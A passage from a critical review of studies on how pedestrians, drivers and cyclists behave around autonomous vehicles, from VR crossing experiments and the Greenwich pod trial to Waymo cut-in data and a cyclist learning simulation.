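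The abstract's claim that exploitation of machines is "absent" in Japan is stronger than the data allow. In the two games combined, Japanese players cooperated with 61 percent of AIs and 69 percent of humans when their partner had cooperated or was expected to. The experiment had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The data do support a smaller difference in Japan than in the United States, mainly in the Trust game.

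Karpus conjectures that fully autonomous taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. But Waymo already runs a large driverless-taxi service in American cities, so people's willingness to exploit machines in a money game has not stopped such a service from growing there.

Nobody lost money when a player in these two games cheated the AI, because the AI's winnings went to no one. An AV, however, often has a passenger, who loses time when someone steps in front of the car. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its winnings went to another person. Pedestrians might therefore treat a car with a visible passenger better than an empty one.

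### Chicken in a headset

In *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) replaced the points with the sight of an approaching car. Volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset and walked across a room towards a virtual road. A car set off from 40 metres away, controlled by software that played sequential chicken, the game in which each side repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. The car could slow from 30 kilometres an hour to 15 but never stopped, because the game's mathematics requires every encounter to end.

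In the first experiment, 11 people crossed ahead of the car in only six of 55 encounters. In the second, nine people crossed first in 12 of 130 encounters. After each encounter, they also said whether the car had behaved more naturally than the time before, so that the experimenter could adjust it. The third experiment took place on a path through a park, with six people and a small one-person vehicle that could slow to 4 kilometres an hour. People crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters, or 34 percent.

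When Camara and colleagues fitted the game to these choices, they estimated the loss from a collision at 330 units and the value of saving time at zero. They had too little data to distinguish 330 from an infinite loss. The zero is unsurprising, since participants had no reason to hurry. Soni and Fox's volunteers, who faced a real but very slow car, acted as if a collision hardly mattered. The two results differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate of how strongly pedestrians want to avoid a collision on a real street.

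The experiment is a weak test of exploitation. Camara and colleagues didn't tell their volunteers that the car was driving itself, and it gave way less than a cautious AV would. They infer from the third experiment that people respond more to how a vehicle moves than to how it looks. This is plausible because crossing became more than three times as common when the vehicle could slow further. But the vehicle's size, the setting and the minimum speed all changed at once, and only six people took part.

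### Driverless pods in Greenwich

Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, studied a 2018 trial of four driverless electric pods in Greenwich, London. Researchers observed people who encountered the pods without having volunteered for an experiment. The pods carried passengers at about 15 kilometres an hour along a path that pedestrians and cyclists had previously had to themselves. Each pod was labelled "driverless", and a steward inside could take over in an emergency.

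Before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated various road users' risk of injury on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the risk to pedestrians about the same among AVs as among ordinary cars, and the risk to AV passengers higher than the current risk to car passengers. The pedestrian ratings contradict the first step in Millard-Ball's argument, that pedestrians will feel safer. However, a British survey that Hulse and colleagues published in 2018 supported it, as did a later American survey of pedestrians and cyclists.

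Two observers then spent five weeks discreetly recording what people did. At an unmarked crossing, 66 pedestrians arrived as a pod approached. Of these, 48 percent crossed in front of it, 41 percent walked behind it and 11 percent waited. In studies of ordinary cars at unmarked crossings, 60 to 65 percent of pedestrians did not wait, so the Greenwich pedestrians look bolder. They also hesitated less often than pedestrians in those studies.

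Hulse classed any crossing that began with the pod within 10 metres as unsafe, because an average adult needs 2.6 seconds to cross the lane and a pod covers 10.8 metres in that time. Just over half of the 32 people who crossed in front of the pod started that close. They were relying on it to slow, but they were probably in little danger if it worked, because a vehicle travelling at 15 kilometres an hour that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard stops in about 2.5 metres. The comparison with ordinary cars is also weak because the data on cars come from other places, where the traffic was probably faster. People may be just as bold in front of a human driver at 15 kilometres an hour.

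Pedestrians were more cautious along the path, where pods and people had to pass each other. When a pod approached head-on, 95 percent of people moved aside, and 73 percent did so when it approached from behind. In most earlier studies of spaces that pedestrians share with ordinary vehicles, pedestrians took priority slightly more often than not. People openly tried to communicate with the pod in only two of the 264 passing encounters. One young man noticed a pod behind him and deliberately stayed in front, forcing it to crawl, then eventually let it pass with an angry remark and gesture. Another man pressed his face against a pod's window, apparently delighted.

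Hulse concluded that Millard-Ball's prediction "was not borne out", at least in the short term. The passing encounters support this better than the crossings do. About 30 percent of the people who met a pod on the path slowed down, a drawback for pedestrians that the game of chicken leaves out. Hulse worried that a person who met many pods would walk more slowly, avoid the route or ride in a pod instead of walking.

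Other direct comparisons found little difference. In a small German study that Hulse reviews, pedestrians and cyclists left as much room when passing a real AV as when passing an ordinary vehicle, and some moved onto the grass. In a Dutch virtual-reality study, most participants refused a four-second gap in front of an AV, while more than half took it in front of a human-driven car. However, the effect of vehicle type was not statistically significant, while the effect of gap size was.

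A Canadian virtual-reality study did find that people preferred to deal with AVs, but its two scenes were not equivalent. Crossing meant jaywalking in the scene with human drivers, while in the AV scene the experimenters told participants that they had priority.

### What people say they would do

Questionnaires can reach more people than headset experiments, but they record intentions rather than behaviour. For *Pedestrian Profiling Based on Road Crossing Decisions* (2025), researchers at Coventry University and Deakin University in Australia asked 281 people, 243 of them in Britain, to imagine an AV approaching at a constant speed. The 16 scenes differed in the AV's distance (40 or 80 metres), the weather, the slope of the road and whether the AV was a small car or a lorry. Participants marked on an unnumbered scale how likely they were to cross, and the researchers scored the marks from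 1 to 20.

The average was highest, at 13.5, for a small car 80 metres away, coming uphill on a sunny day. It was lowest, at 6.0, for a lorry 40 metres away, coming downhill in the rain. At 48 kilometres an hour, the speed the researchers assumed, the car would arrive in six seconds and the lorry in three. The researchers then sorted people by their answers into 52 "risk-averse", 202 "indecisive" and 27 "resolute" pedestrians. The resolute group was the most willing to cross, and none of the four factors alone significantly affected its answers, though the researchers caution that real effects can go undetected in so small a group. If that group exists on real streets, a small minority might account for much of the risky crossing.

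Every vehicle in the questionnaire was an AV, so the answers cannot show whether people would treat a human driver differently. William Payre, one of the researchers, drew a similar conclusion about the slope of the road when Coventry University (2025) announced the results: "It wasn't about the AV, it was about their own experience."

*Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022) surveyed 493 people in Australia about risky crossings in front of fully automated and human-driven vehicles. In some of the scenes, people were more willing to cross in front of the automated vehicle. People who trusted the automated vehicles more also had stronger intentions to cross. This is the most direct support for Millard-Ball among the questionnaires, but it applies to only some of the scenes and rests on what people said they would do. Respondents may have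 overstated their willingness to cross because they faced no danger, or understated it because they had no reason to hurry.

QUT (2024) reported that nearby pedestrians had the most influence on survey respondents' decisions to cross around AVs. One person who steps out safely may therefore encourage others who have never encountered an AV to do the same.

### Learning from repeated encounters

Most of these studies cannot show whether people learn from repeated encounters. The players in the economic games made their choices in a single encounter, and the Greenwich observers did not follow individuals from one encounter to the next. Camara and colleagues did give people several encounters. They noticed that most crossings in the first experiment came after the early trials, as people became more confident about how the car drove, but they recorded only six crossings in that experiment.

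The clearest report of learned exploitation comes from trials of small driverless shuttles on streets in France and Greece. Madigan and colleagues (2019) analysed video from the trials. Camara and colleagues recount that the shuttles stopped for anyone who stepped in front, and that after a few days some pedestrians appeared to have learned this and began doing it on purpose. This happened about once every three hours. At that rate, a passenger on a ten-minute ride would experience it about one time in 18, which is an annoyance but not the paralysis the game predicts. The video doesn't show people's motives, so some of them may have been testing the shuttle out of curiosity.

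Hulse reads the same study more cautiously. The study found no evidence that people changed course or stopped to let the shuttles go first, but it did not separate crossing from passing, and it included some marked crossings, where pedestrians might expect priority anyway.

Coventry's researchers measured learning directly in a virtual-reality experiment published in April 2026. Thirty people crossed in front of AVs in two sessions, under conditions that varied as in the questionnaire, except that mist replaced rain. In the second session, people started to cross 31 percent earlier and looked at the vehicle 59 percent less. They also had 56 percent fewer of the small electrical skin responses that accompany arousal.

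These are large changes for one extra session. They could reflect recalibration or participants getting used to the headset. A control group facing human-driven cars would have separated the two explanations, but all the vehicles were AVs.

The experimenters also put some participants under time pressure. These people decided about 47 percent faster, walked 30 percent faster and looked at the AV 91 percent less than those who were not in a hurry. Time pressure affected looking more than the second session did, and a hurried person on a real street might be similarly inattentive to any car.

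Mbelekani and Yang found no research that had followed people for years. They suggest that pedestrians may adapt within a few encounters, because they only have to learn whether the vehicle will stop, not how its system works.

### Displays that announce a stop

An AV can shorten this learning by signalling what it will do. Engineers have tried replacing the driver's nod or wave with light bands, symbols and written messages on the outside of the car. Mbelekani and Yang describe several experiments in which people learned to rely on these signals.

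In one experiment, people watched videos in three sessions, seven to nine days apart. The car had no display, a display showing that it was driving itself, or one that also showed what it intended to do. The displays helped people understand the situation, and people came to trust and rely on the fuller display more with exposure. In another experiment, people in a pedestrian simulator understood flashing headlights almost at once but needed about 12 trials to learn the meaning of a slowly pulsing band of light. In a third, which tested several designs, the written word "WALK" was the least ambiguous, so people had little to learn.

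A reliable display should save people time and worry, but it is dangerous if they look at the display instead of the car. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues at simulated British junctions, people turned their heads least often when the car had a display and the road had a zebra crossing. Looking less is harmless as long as the display is right. When a display was lit on a car that was not slowing down, about a third of pedestrians walked into the road. The share might be lower on a real street, where they could be hurt.

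The evidence is mixed on whether displays make people less watchful over time. Yang and colleagues found that people turned their heads less often with practice when the car had no display, but found no consistent trend when it had one. They suggest this was because their car edged forward while yielding, which made its behaviour hard to interpret. In another experiment, which used videos on a desktop computer, people responded faster and glanced less often over time whatever the display looked like, so familiarity alone can apparently reduce attention.

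Hulse doubts that AVs need displays. People approach from every side, some cannot see or hear well, and in a big city many do not share a language. The Greenwich pedestrians did not try to signal to the pods at the crossing. If people already judge a vehicle by how it moves, slowing early and visibly conveys the same message as a display, without the risk that a sign lights up on a car that keeps going.

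### After the car fails to stop

These experiments give much more evidence about how people gain confidence than about how they lose it. The experiment with the misleading display shows what people did while the display was lit, but not how they crossed afterwards. Camara's car never stopped completely, so people did not learn from it to count on a stop, and the Greenwich trial had no collisions. None of the results show how people crossed after a car that usually yielded had braked late.

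Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from past results, is a simple model of how pedestrians might learn to trust AVs. After s successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of another success at (s + 1) / (n + 2). A pedestrian who has seen an AV stop 1,000 times out of 1,000 would put the chance of another stop at 1,001/1,002, just above 99.9 percent. With the payoffs used for the crosswalk, that is barely enough to justify stepping out. After one failure, the estimate falls to 1,001/1,003, or 99.8 percent, and the pedestrian should wait. About 1,000 more stops without another failure would bring the estimate back to 99.9 percent.

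Nobody keeps such a count, and someone a car has nearly hit may become far more cautious than the rule implies. People also hear about failures they did not see. Hulse cites research suggesting that a widely publicised crash, such as the one that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, can make people more worried about AVs in the short term.

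## Human drivers who cut in front of Waymo cars

A driver who pulls in front of an AV risks much less than a pedestrian who steps in front of one. The two cars are travelling the same way at similar speeds, so if the AV fails to make room, the result will probably be a dented bumper. By the crosswalk formula, a person with less to lose needs less certainty that the AV will yield, so drivers should take advantage of cautious cars sooner than pedestrians do, as Volvo feared.

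The most direct evidence comes from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, May 2026), which reports how much room drivers leave when they cut in. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings from the sensors on Waymo's cars, which track nearby vehicles as well as the Waymo itself. The analysis is limited to 25,906 scenes in which the Waymo drove at 18 kilometres an hour or more for at least five seconds.

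Their software then searched these scenes for cut-ins, meaning lane changes that end just ahead of another vehicle. The merging car had to enter the lane within 25 metres of the car it cut in front of, and the lane change had to take 0.5 to 6 seconds. The gap was the distance from the merging car's rear bumper to the following car's front bumper when the merging car entered the lane. The figures below are medians, except for counts and percentages.

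| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap at entry, following car at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Speed of the merging car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| How much faster the merging car was | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Smallest distance during the lane change | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |
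| Following car's loss of speed over the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

Drivers left about two metres less in front of a Waymo than in front of a human-driven car, a reduction of a fifth. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, and most of it remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the following car was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres an hour (291 Waymos and 1,007 human-driven cars). The difference looks larger in seconds. The medians imply speeds of about 45 kilometres an hour for the Waymos and about 34 for the human-driven cars, which give gaps of roughly 0.6 and 1.0 seconds.

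The gaps drivers left in front of Waymos and in front of other people still overlap heavily. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the one ahead of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57 percent of the time. But drivers left gaps of less than five metres more often in front of other people than in front of a Waymo. If drivers were counting on the Waymo to give way whatever they did, these very short gaps should have been more common in front of it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents them, but they measured the gap at entry, so the Waymo would have had to start slowing beforehand. Dense, slow traffic may explain the difference better, since people merge into short spaces there, and the human-driven cars in the sample were slower.

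### A gap that is usually growing

A short gap is dangerous mainly when the car behind is catching up. In 91.4 percent of cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the merging car was at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was steady or growing. At the median speeds, a gap of 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo would grow to about 11.4 metres within two seconds, and a gap of 9.57 metres in front of a human driver would grow to about 11.7 metres, so the two gaps would be nearly equal.

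The Waymo was closing on the merging car in only 61 cases. The median time to collision in those cases was 10.2 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds for human-driven cars, and the difference was not statistically significant. Alhuraish and colleagues cite research in which rear-end near-crashes cluster at times to collision below two seconds.

The case used to illustrate the typical cut-in is far from typical. The merging driver enters 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo and then brakes, so the Waymo closes in at up to 4.4 metres a second and the time to collision falls to 1.1 seconds. The gap matches the median, but the Waymo was catching up in only a small minority of cases, and this one is extreme even among those.

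Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps, exploitation and recalibration. In support of exploitation, they argue that drivers approach the Waymo at a higher closing speed and so must expect it to make room. Elsewhere they describe the Waymo as the faster car, but their speed figures show the merging car pulling away, so its driver does not need the Waymo to do anything.

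Ordinary overtaking would produce the same figures. Drivers will pass a Waymo that travels at or below the speed limit and return to its lane once they are ahead. The faster they pass, the less room they need to leave. Matching the cases by the following car's speed does not remove this effect, because it does not control for the difference in speed between the two cars.

Two of the reported medians are inconsistent, which casts doubt on the measurements. The smallest distance during a lane change cannot be larger than the distance at the moment of entry, because entry is part of the lane change. Yet the median smallest distance is 12.10 metres and the median gap at entry is 7.58, and the figures for human-driven cars have the same problem. The excess is roughly a car's length, so one set of distances may have been measured from centre to centre and the other from bumper to bumper. If the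 smallest distances are more reliable, the difference between the groups shrinks from 1.99 metres to 1.11.

The median lane change also lasted only 0.60 seconds in both groups, barely above the software's half-second minimum. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same recordings and found average durations of 3.6 seconds for brisk lane changes and 4.6 for gentle ones. They timed the whole lane change, while Alhuraish and colleagues started timing partway through. Even so, 0.6 seconds is very little time for a car to enter a lane and settle in it, so some of the 3,878 events may not be complete lane changes.

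### What the recordings can show

Waymo made the dataset to help researchers predict how road users move, and chose the scenes for that purpose. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo searched a far larger body of driving for merges, lane changes, turns across traffic, close encounters and hard acceleration. The 100,000 or so 20-second clips are therefore not a random sample, and 7.58 metres is not the gap a Waymo usually encounters. The comparison with human-driven cars could still hold if the search favoured close merges equally in both groups, but nobody has checked whether it did.

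Waymo says in its *FAQ* for the dataset that researchers cannot use it to evaluate how real vehicles perform. The recordings include trips driven by the software and trips driven by a person, and nothing in them distinguishes the two. Some of the 706 drivers may therefore have cut in front of a Waymo driven by a person. This mixture would make drivers' response to AVs look weaker than it is if they respond to how an AV moves, but would make little difference if they respond to the sensors on its roof.

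Most of these drivers could also see someone in the driver's seat. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company's cars drove 65,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020, compared with 6.1 million miles there with a trained operator on board in 2019 alone. The clips date from before 2021, when few drivers can have met many Waymos, so they provide little evidence of what people have learned since. Adaptation could be stronger now that driverless Waymos are common in several cities.

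The cars have changed as well. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares the dataset's clips with the researchers' own helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix from January 2023. When a traffic light turned green, the taxis followed the car ahead across the junction about two seconds behind it, closer than any Waymo in the public data. This is based on seven cases, and the researchers caution that the two sets of data differ in place, period and equipment.

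Waymo's processing may also distort the recordings, because its software uses later frames to correct earlier ones, which smooths out sudden movements. Zhang and colleagues found that the dataset contains too few short headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) and too little abrupt braking. The data also seem to overstate the spacing between human drivers. The second car in a queue at a green light set off 2.89 seconds after the first in Waymo's data, compared with 2.31 seconds in an earlier study that used traffic cameras at three American junctions. A similar error in moving traffic could account for part of the two-metre difference, but only if it affected pairs of human-driven cars more than pairs that included the Waymo.

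### Room that invites a merge

A car that keeps a long distance from the vehicle ahead leaves space for others to move into. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce shorter gaps even if drivers' willingness to cut in hasn't changed. A human driver who sees someone signalling may close up and prevent the merge, so it never enters the data. In front of a Waymo, the same attempt succeeds and counts as a short gap. Researchers who study gap acceptance usually need data on both refused and accepted gaps, but this study has only accepted ones.

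The counts cannot show whether drivers cut in on Waymos more often than on other cars. Alhuraish and colleagues found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars. They attribute this to the Waymo's longer following distance, which they say offers fewer opportunities to cut in, but a longer distance ought to offer more. The difference more likely arises because each scene contains one Waymo and often many other cars within the 75 metres that the researchers searched.

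They recommend that AVs on highways keep at least two metres of extra room when other cars are alongside. This would protect passengers from being left with a short gap when a car cuts in, but it would also widen the gap that attracts drivers to merge. They also ask whether AVs should vary their behaviour slightly so that drivers cannot predict it, which is similar to Yoo and Slavkovik's proposal for pedestrians.

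Chung and colleagues found no sign in the same dataset that people merge more aggressively in front of a Waymo. They used an algorithm to sort the merging cars in 7,636 lane changes into two groups by ten measures of their movement, including the time taken, the angle, and the acceleration. They called the brisker group "defective" and the gentler group "cooperative". The brisker group included 38.6 percent of the human drivers who merged ahead of a Waymo (659 of 1,706) and 43.1 percent of those who merged ahead of another human driver (2,328 of 5,397).

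Both results can be true, because the ten measures do not include the gap a driver leaves. A driver may merge smoothly and still leave less room, for example when finishing an easy overtake. Chung and colleagues also warn that, because of inaccuracies in the dataset, their work demonstrates a method but does not support conclusions about drivers. The same caution applies to the 706 cut-ins.

They then estimated payoffs from the drivers' behaviour and classified each lane change by the game it resembled. From the merging driver's side, only four of the 7,636 lane changes were games of chicken, and most were not dilemmas. This evidence is indirect because the payoffs come from a fitted model, but it suggests that the standoff Millard-Ball described at the crosswalk is rare between cars changing lanes.

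### Drivers who are told the car drives itself

Field tests avoid the problem of unequal traffic by having each person meet both kinds of car. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 men this way on a quiet three-kilometre road in the Netherlands. The "AV" was a Toyota Prius with a professional driver. For some runs the researchers disguised it with a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to hide his hands. He drove the same way with and without the disguise, so any difference in the participants' behaviour came from what they believed about the car.

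Each participant sat in his own car at the roadside as the Prius approached at 40 kilometres an hour. He kept a hand raised while he would still have pulled out in front of it, and lowered it when the gap became too small. The participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposed AV. Nine of them then read a note describing the car as very safe and good at predicting others, and their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Another eight read a note warning that the car could miss things, and their gaps did not change significantly. An AV's reputation can therefore change the gap a driver accepts before the driver has any experience of the car.

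Nobody pulled out, so the participants ran no risk, and at that speed 7.6 seconds is still about 84 metres. The overtaking part of the test is closer to a cut-in. After passing the Prius, the men returned to their lane with a significantly shorter headway when the car looked like an AV. Each participant met the disguised car only six times, and a sample of 18 mostly well-educated men is weak evidence about drivers in general.

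The test found no difference in following distance, and half the participants stayed farther behind the supposed AV than behind the ordinary car. Other researchers have found closer following. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2019), Rahmati and others had people drive behind Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt. According to Soni and colleagues, the nine drivers kept shorter headways behind the AV and drove more smoothly. Alhuraish and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing more variable speeds, so the two summaries imply opposite effects on traffic.

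Recordings from real traffic also mostly point to shorter headways. According to Alhuraish and colleagues, *Characterizing car-following behaviors of human drivers when following automated vehicles* (Wen and others, 2022) reported them behind Waymo cars. *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* (Wen, Jian and He, 2023), which used Waymo's open data, again found that people follow Waymos differently from human-driven cars. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* reports shorter and less variable headways behind the AVs of Lyft, a ride-hailing company, but part of its human comparison data comes from a separate collection of traffic recordings.

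A driver can follow an AV closely without taking advantage of it. A car that speeds up and slows down smoothly is easier to follow, and a driver who keeps a steadier distance behind it may reasonably keep a shorter one.

### Recognition and movement

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, tested whether drivers react to the AV's driving or to the knowledge that it is an AV. Ten drivers each made 14 runs behind an AV or a human-driven car. When they could not tell the two apart, they followed both in the same way. When they could, they split into "believers", who followed the AV more closely, "skeptics", who hung back, and a third group, who followed both cars in the same way. The average following distance in a small sample therefore depends on how many believers it includes, which may be why small studies disagree.

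If that holds generally, an unmarked AV would get no special treatment, as Volvo hoped. But Zhao's drivers were following a car in its lane, where there is little to negotiate. The way the AV moves matters more at a junction. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment in which 50 New York drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and met simulated AVs at a four-way junction with yield signs. One kind of AV always yielded, another never yielded, and a third imitated human decisions. The AV adjusted its speed to arrive at about the same time as the participant.

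In the scenario where neither car clearly had the right of way, participants went first in 36 of 49 encounters with the always-yielding AV, 30 of 50 with the imitator and 3 of 50 with the AV that never yielded. People took priority when an AV offered it, but only slightly more often with the always-yielding AV than with the imitator, and they still let the always-yielding one go first about a quarter of the time.

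Broaddus and colleagues also modelled participants' pedal use and found that, where the right of way was unclear, people accelerated earlier with the yielding AV than with the other two. The model covers only encounters in which the AV eventually went first, which leaves 13 trials for the yielding AV. The participants may also have accelerated because they saw the other car slowing, as they would with a courteous human driver, without expecting an AV to behave differently.

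### The car behind

When someone cuts in front of an AV, the AV slows to make room, and the driver behind it has to slow too. In a typical cut-in, that driver loses 2.4 kilometres an hour over two seconds, an average deceleration of about 0.3 m/s², which is a small fraction of that in hard braking.

Some merges slow the car behind much more. Chung and colleagues also sorted the cars behind each merge into groups, one of which braked at up to 3.0 m/s² on average and lost about 18 kilometres an hour. When a human driver merged ahead, Waymos were in that group in 33 percent of cases and human drivers in 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the dataset understates abrupt braking, which suggests that the real decelerations were sharper. A driver who follows an AV closely because it usually drives smoothly has less time to react when it brakes.

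In reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, rear-end collisions make up 57.5 percent of crashes involving AVs, compared with 27.9 percent for human-driven vehicles. In most of the AV rear-end collisions, a human driver hit the AV, as in the early collisions of Google's cars.

Rear-end collisions can make up a high share of an AV's crashes without happening at a high rate, because the AV avoids most other crashes. Suppose human-driven cars are in 100 crashes over some distance. About 28 are rear-end collisions, and if a car is as often in front as behind, it is hit from behind in about 14. Peña's figure of a fifth as many injury crashes would leave a Waymo with 20 over the same distance. If 57.5 percent of those were rear-end collisions and the Waymo was always in front, other drivers would hit it from behind 11 or 12 times, compared with about 14 for the human-driven cars.

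The two sources cover different fleets and different kinds of crash, so the calculation is only an illustration. It implies that an AV could be far safer than a human driver overall and still be hit from behind nearly as often. Preventing these crashes depends mostly on the driver behind, and the AV can help only by braking earlier and more gently.

It is hard to tell from crash totals whether unexpected braking causes these rear-end collisions, because the totals also include cases where a distracted driver hit a car that stopped normally at a red light. American crash data on anti-lock brakes are still the best evidence that sharper stopping can cause rear-end collisions. To determine whether an AV's braking caused a crash, investigators would need to know how hard it braked, whether a careful human would have braked there, and how closely the other driver was following.

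It is also unclear whether a Waymo's caution contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider and left the scene. A rider can also run into a human-driven car that slows for a good reason. But motorcyclists are more exposed than car passengers in such crashes, because they have no car body or seat belt to protect them, and a collision that only dents a bumper can throw them into the next lane.

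## Cyclists who learn from flawless cars and then meet human drivers

Carry-over, in which people expect human drivers to behave like AVs, would be harder to trace than drivers running into the back of AVs, because there may be no AV at the scene to record in the crash report. In *The perils of perfect performance*, Thompson, Read and colleagues (2020) simulated how carry-over could arise among cyclists in a city where AVs never hit anyone.

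Thompson and colleagues used agent-based modelling, which involves programming many simple individuals, letting them interact and observing the patterns that emerge. Their simulated city is a grid of 4,356 junctions without traffic lights, shared by 2,000 human-driven cars and 500 cyclists. The time steps have no equivalent in seconds, and the traffic is not meant to match that of a real city. They describe it as a model of learning more than of traffic.

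The AVs in this city recognise every other vehicle, always yield and never collide. The human drivers try to be careful but sometimes fail, and they get better at avoiding cyclists as they meet more of them. Researchers often cite this improvement to explain "safety in numbers", the observation that each cyclist's risk falls as cycling becomes more common.

Thompson and colleagues added 500 AVs to the simulated traffic at step 100 of 200. In a comparison run, they added 500 human-driven cars instead. In a longer run, AVs replaced the 2,000 cars one at a time over 2,000 steps. They repeated each run under 81 combinations of settings, such as how long people remember and how easily they notice one another.

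### How the simulated cyclists learn

Each cyclist has a number, V, for how strongly they expect the vehicles they meet to be AVs. When a cyclist meets an AV, V rises by a fixed share of its distance from the maximum:

ΔV = αβωσ × (λ − V)

Here λ is the maximum, α is how recognisable AVs are, and β, which is always 1 for cyclists, is how noticeable the road is. ω is the cyclist's intention to ride safely, and σ is their ability to do so. The fixed share is the product of α, β, ω and σ. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 to describe conditioning, as when a dog learns to expect food after a bell.

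Suppose the share is one half, the maximum (λ) is 1 and the cyclist has never met an AV. The first encounter raises V to 0.5. The second adds half of the remaining 0.5, bringing V to 0.75, and the third brings it to 0.875. A cyclist who then meets no AV for longer than their memory span (15, 30 or 45 steps) forgets by the same rule, with λ set to 0. V would fall to 0.44 in one step and 0.22 in the next.

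The higher V is, the less likely the cyclist is to slow down at a junction. If the chance of not slowing were equal to V, a cyclist with a V of 0.875 would slow for only one vehicle in eight. Not slowing is harmless when the vehicle is an AV, because the AV stops. But if the cyclist mistakes a human-driven car for an AV, the two may reach the same spot at the same time. The simulation then records a conflict (a potential crash) with a probability that depends on how well the driver has adapted to cyclists.

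The rule has two odd consequences. Because V responds only to AVs, a near miss with a human driver doesn't make a cyclist more careful, though it probably would in reality. And because ω is part of the learning rate, cyclists who are more intent on riding safely learn to rely on AVs faster.

### Results of the three runs

The table compares conflicts in the 50 steps before and after the new vehicles arrived, averaged over all settings.

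| Vehicles added | Conflicts per step before | Conflicts per step after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 AVs | 54.73 | 56.13 | +2.6% |
| 500 human-driven cars | 54.51 | 62.94 | +15.5% |

In the simulation, all the conflicts after the AVs arrived were between cyclists and human drivers. The number of human drivers had not increased, so conflicts per human driver rose by about 2.6 percent. Adding human-driven cars instead caused six times as many extra conflicts. For a city whose traffic will grow anyway, this suggests that adding AVs would cause fewer conflicts, even if cyclists carry habits learned around AVs into encounters with human drivers.

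Longer memories made the increase in conflicts smaller, because drivers' continued alertness to cyclists outweighed the cyclists' longer memory of AVs. Conflicts were also rarer when drivers could see cyclists more easily. Making AVs more recognisable had almost no effect. The simulation produced 55.86, 56.21 and 56.15 conflicts per step at recognisability settings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that AVs may need to look clearly different from other cars. Their results do not support this, because α only changes how fast V rises and does not help a cyclist tell one car from another. The advice may still be right, but it conflicts with Volvo's plan to leave its test cars unmarked to prevent bullying.

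In a simulation by Thompson and colleagues, conflicts fell as AVs gradually replaced human-driven cars, but at first more slowly than the number of human-driven cars did. Cyclists who had got used to AVs failed to yield to the remaining drivers, so the risk from each of those drivers rose, most noticeably until between a quarter and half of the cars had been replaced. After that, conflicts fell faster. Cyclists stopped less often for AVs and travelled faster, so they met the remaining drivers more often, and those drivers became more careful. Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would happen on real streets.

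They report the shape of this curve but not the size of the shortfall, though the run with 500 added AVs gives a rough estimate of it. Those AVs made up a fifth of the motor vehicles. If they had replaced a fifth of the human-driven cars and raised the risk from the rest by the same 2.6 percent, conflicts would have fallen by 18 percent instead of 20. The risk from each remaining driver would have to rise by 25 percent to cancel the benefit, or double if half the cars were replaced.

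### An assumed mechanism

Thompson and colleagues programmed their cyclists to rely on AVs and sometimes to confuse them with other cars, so the simulation cannot show that real cyclists would do either. They also did not base the learning rate or the memory spans on measurements of cyclists. They report no run in which AVs arrive but cyclists do not learn, so it is unclear how much of the 2.6 percent comes from learning. Human drivers in the simulation do not adapt to AVs, although some real drivers appear to.

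An earlier simulation by the same lead author suggests that safety in numbers can occur without drivers learning. In *Reconsidering the Safety in Numbers Effect for Vulnerable Road Users*, Thompson, Savino and Stevenson (2014) steadily added bicycles to a grid with 2,000 cars, and nobody in the simulation learned anything. Because cyclists gathered on the same routes, away from cars, doubling their number raised collisions by only about 27 percent, close to what researchers have observed in real cities. When the researchers made cyclists spread out, doubling their number raised collisions by about 80 percent. The faster fall in conflicts in the 2020 simulation, however, does depend on drivers learning.

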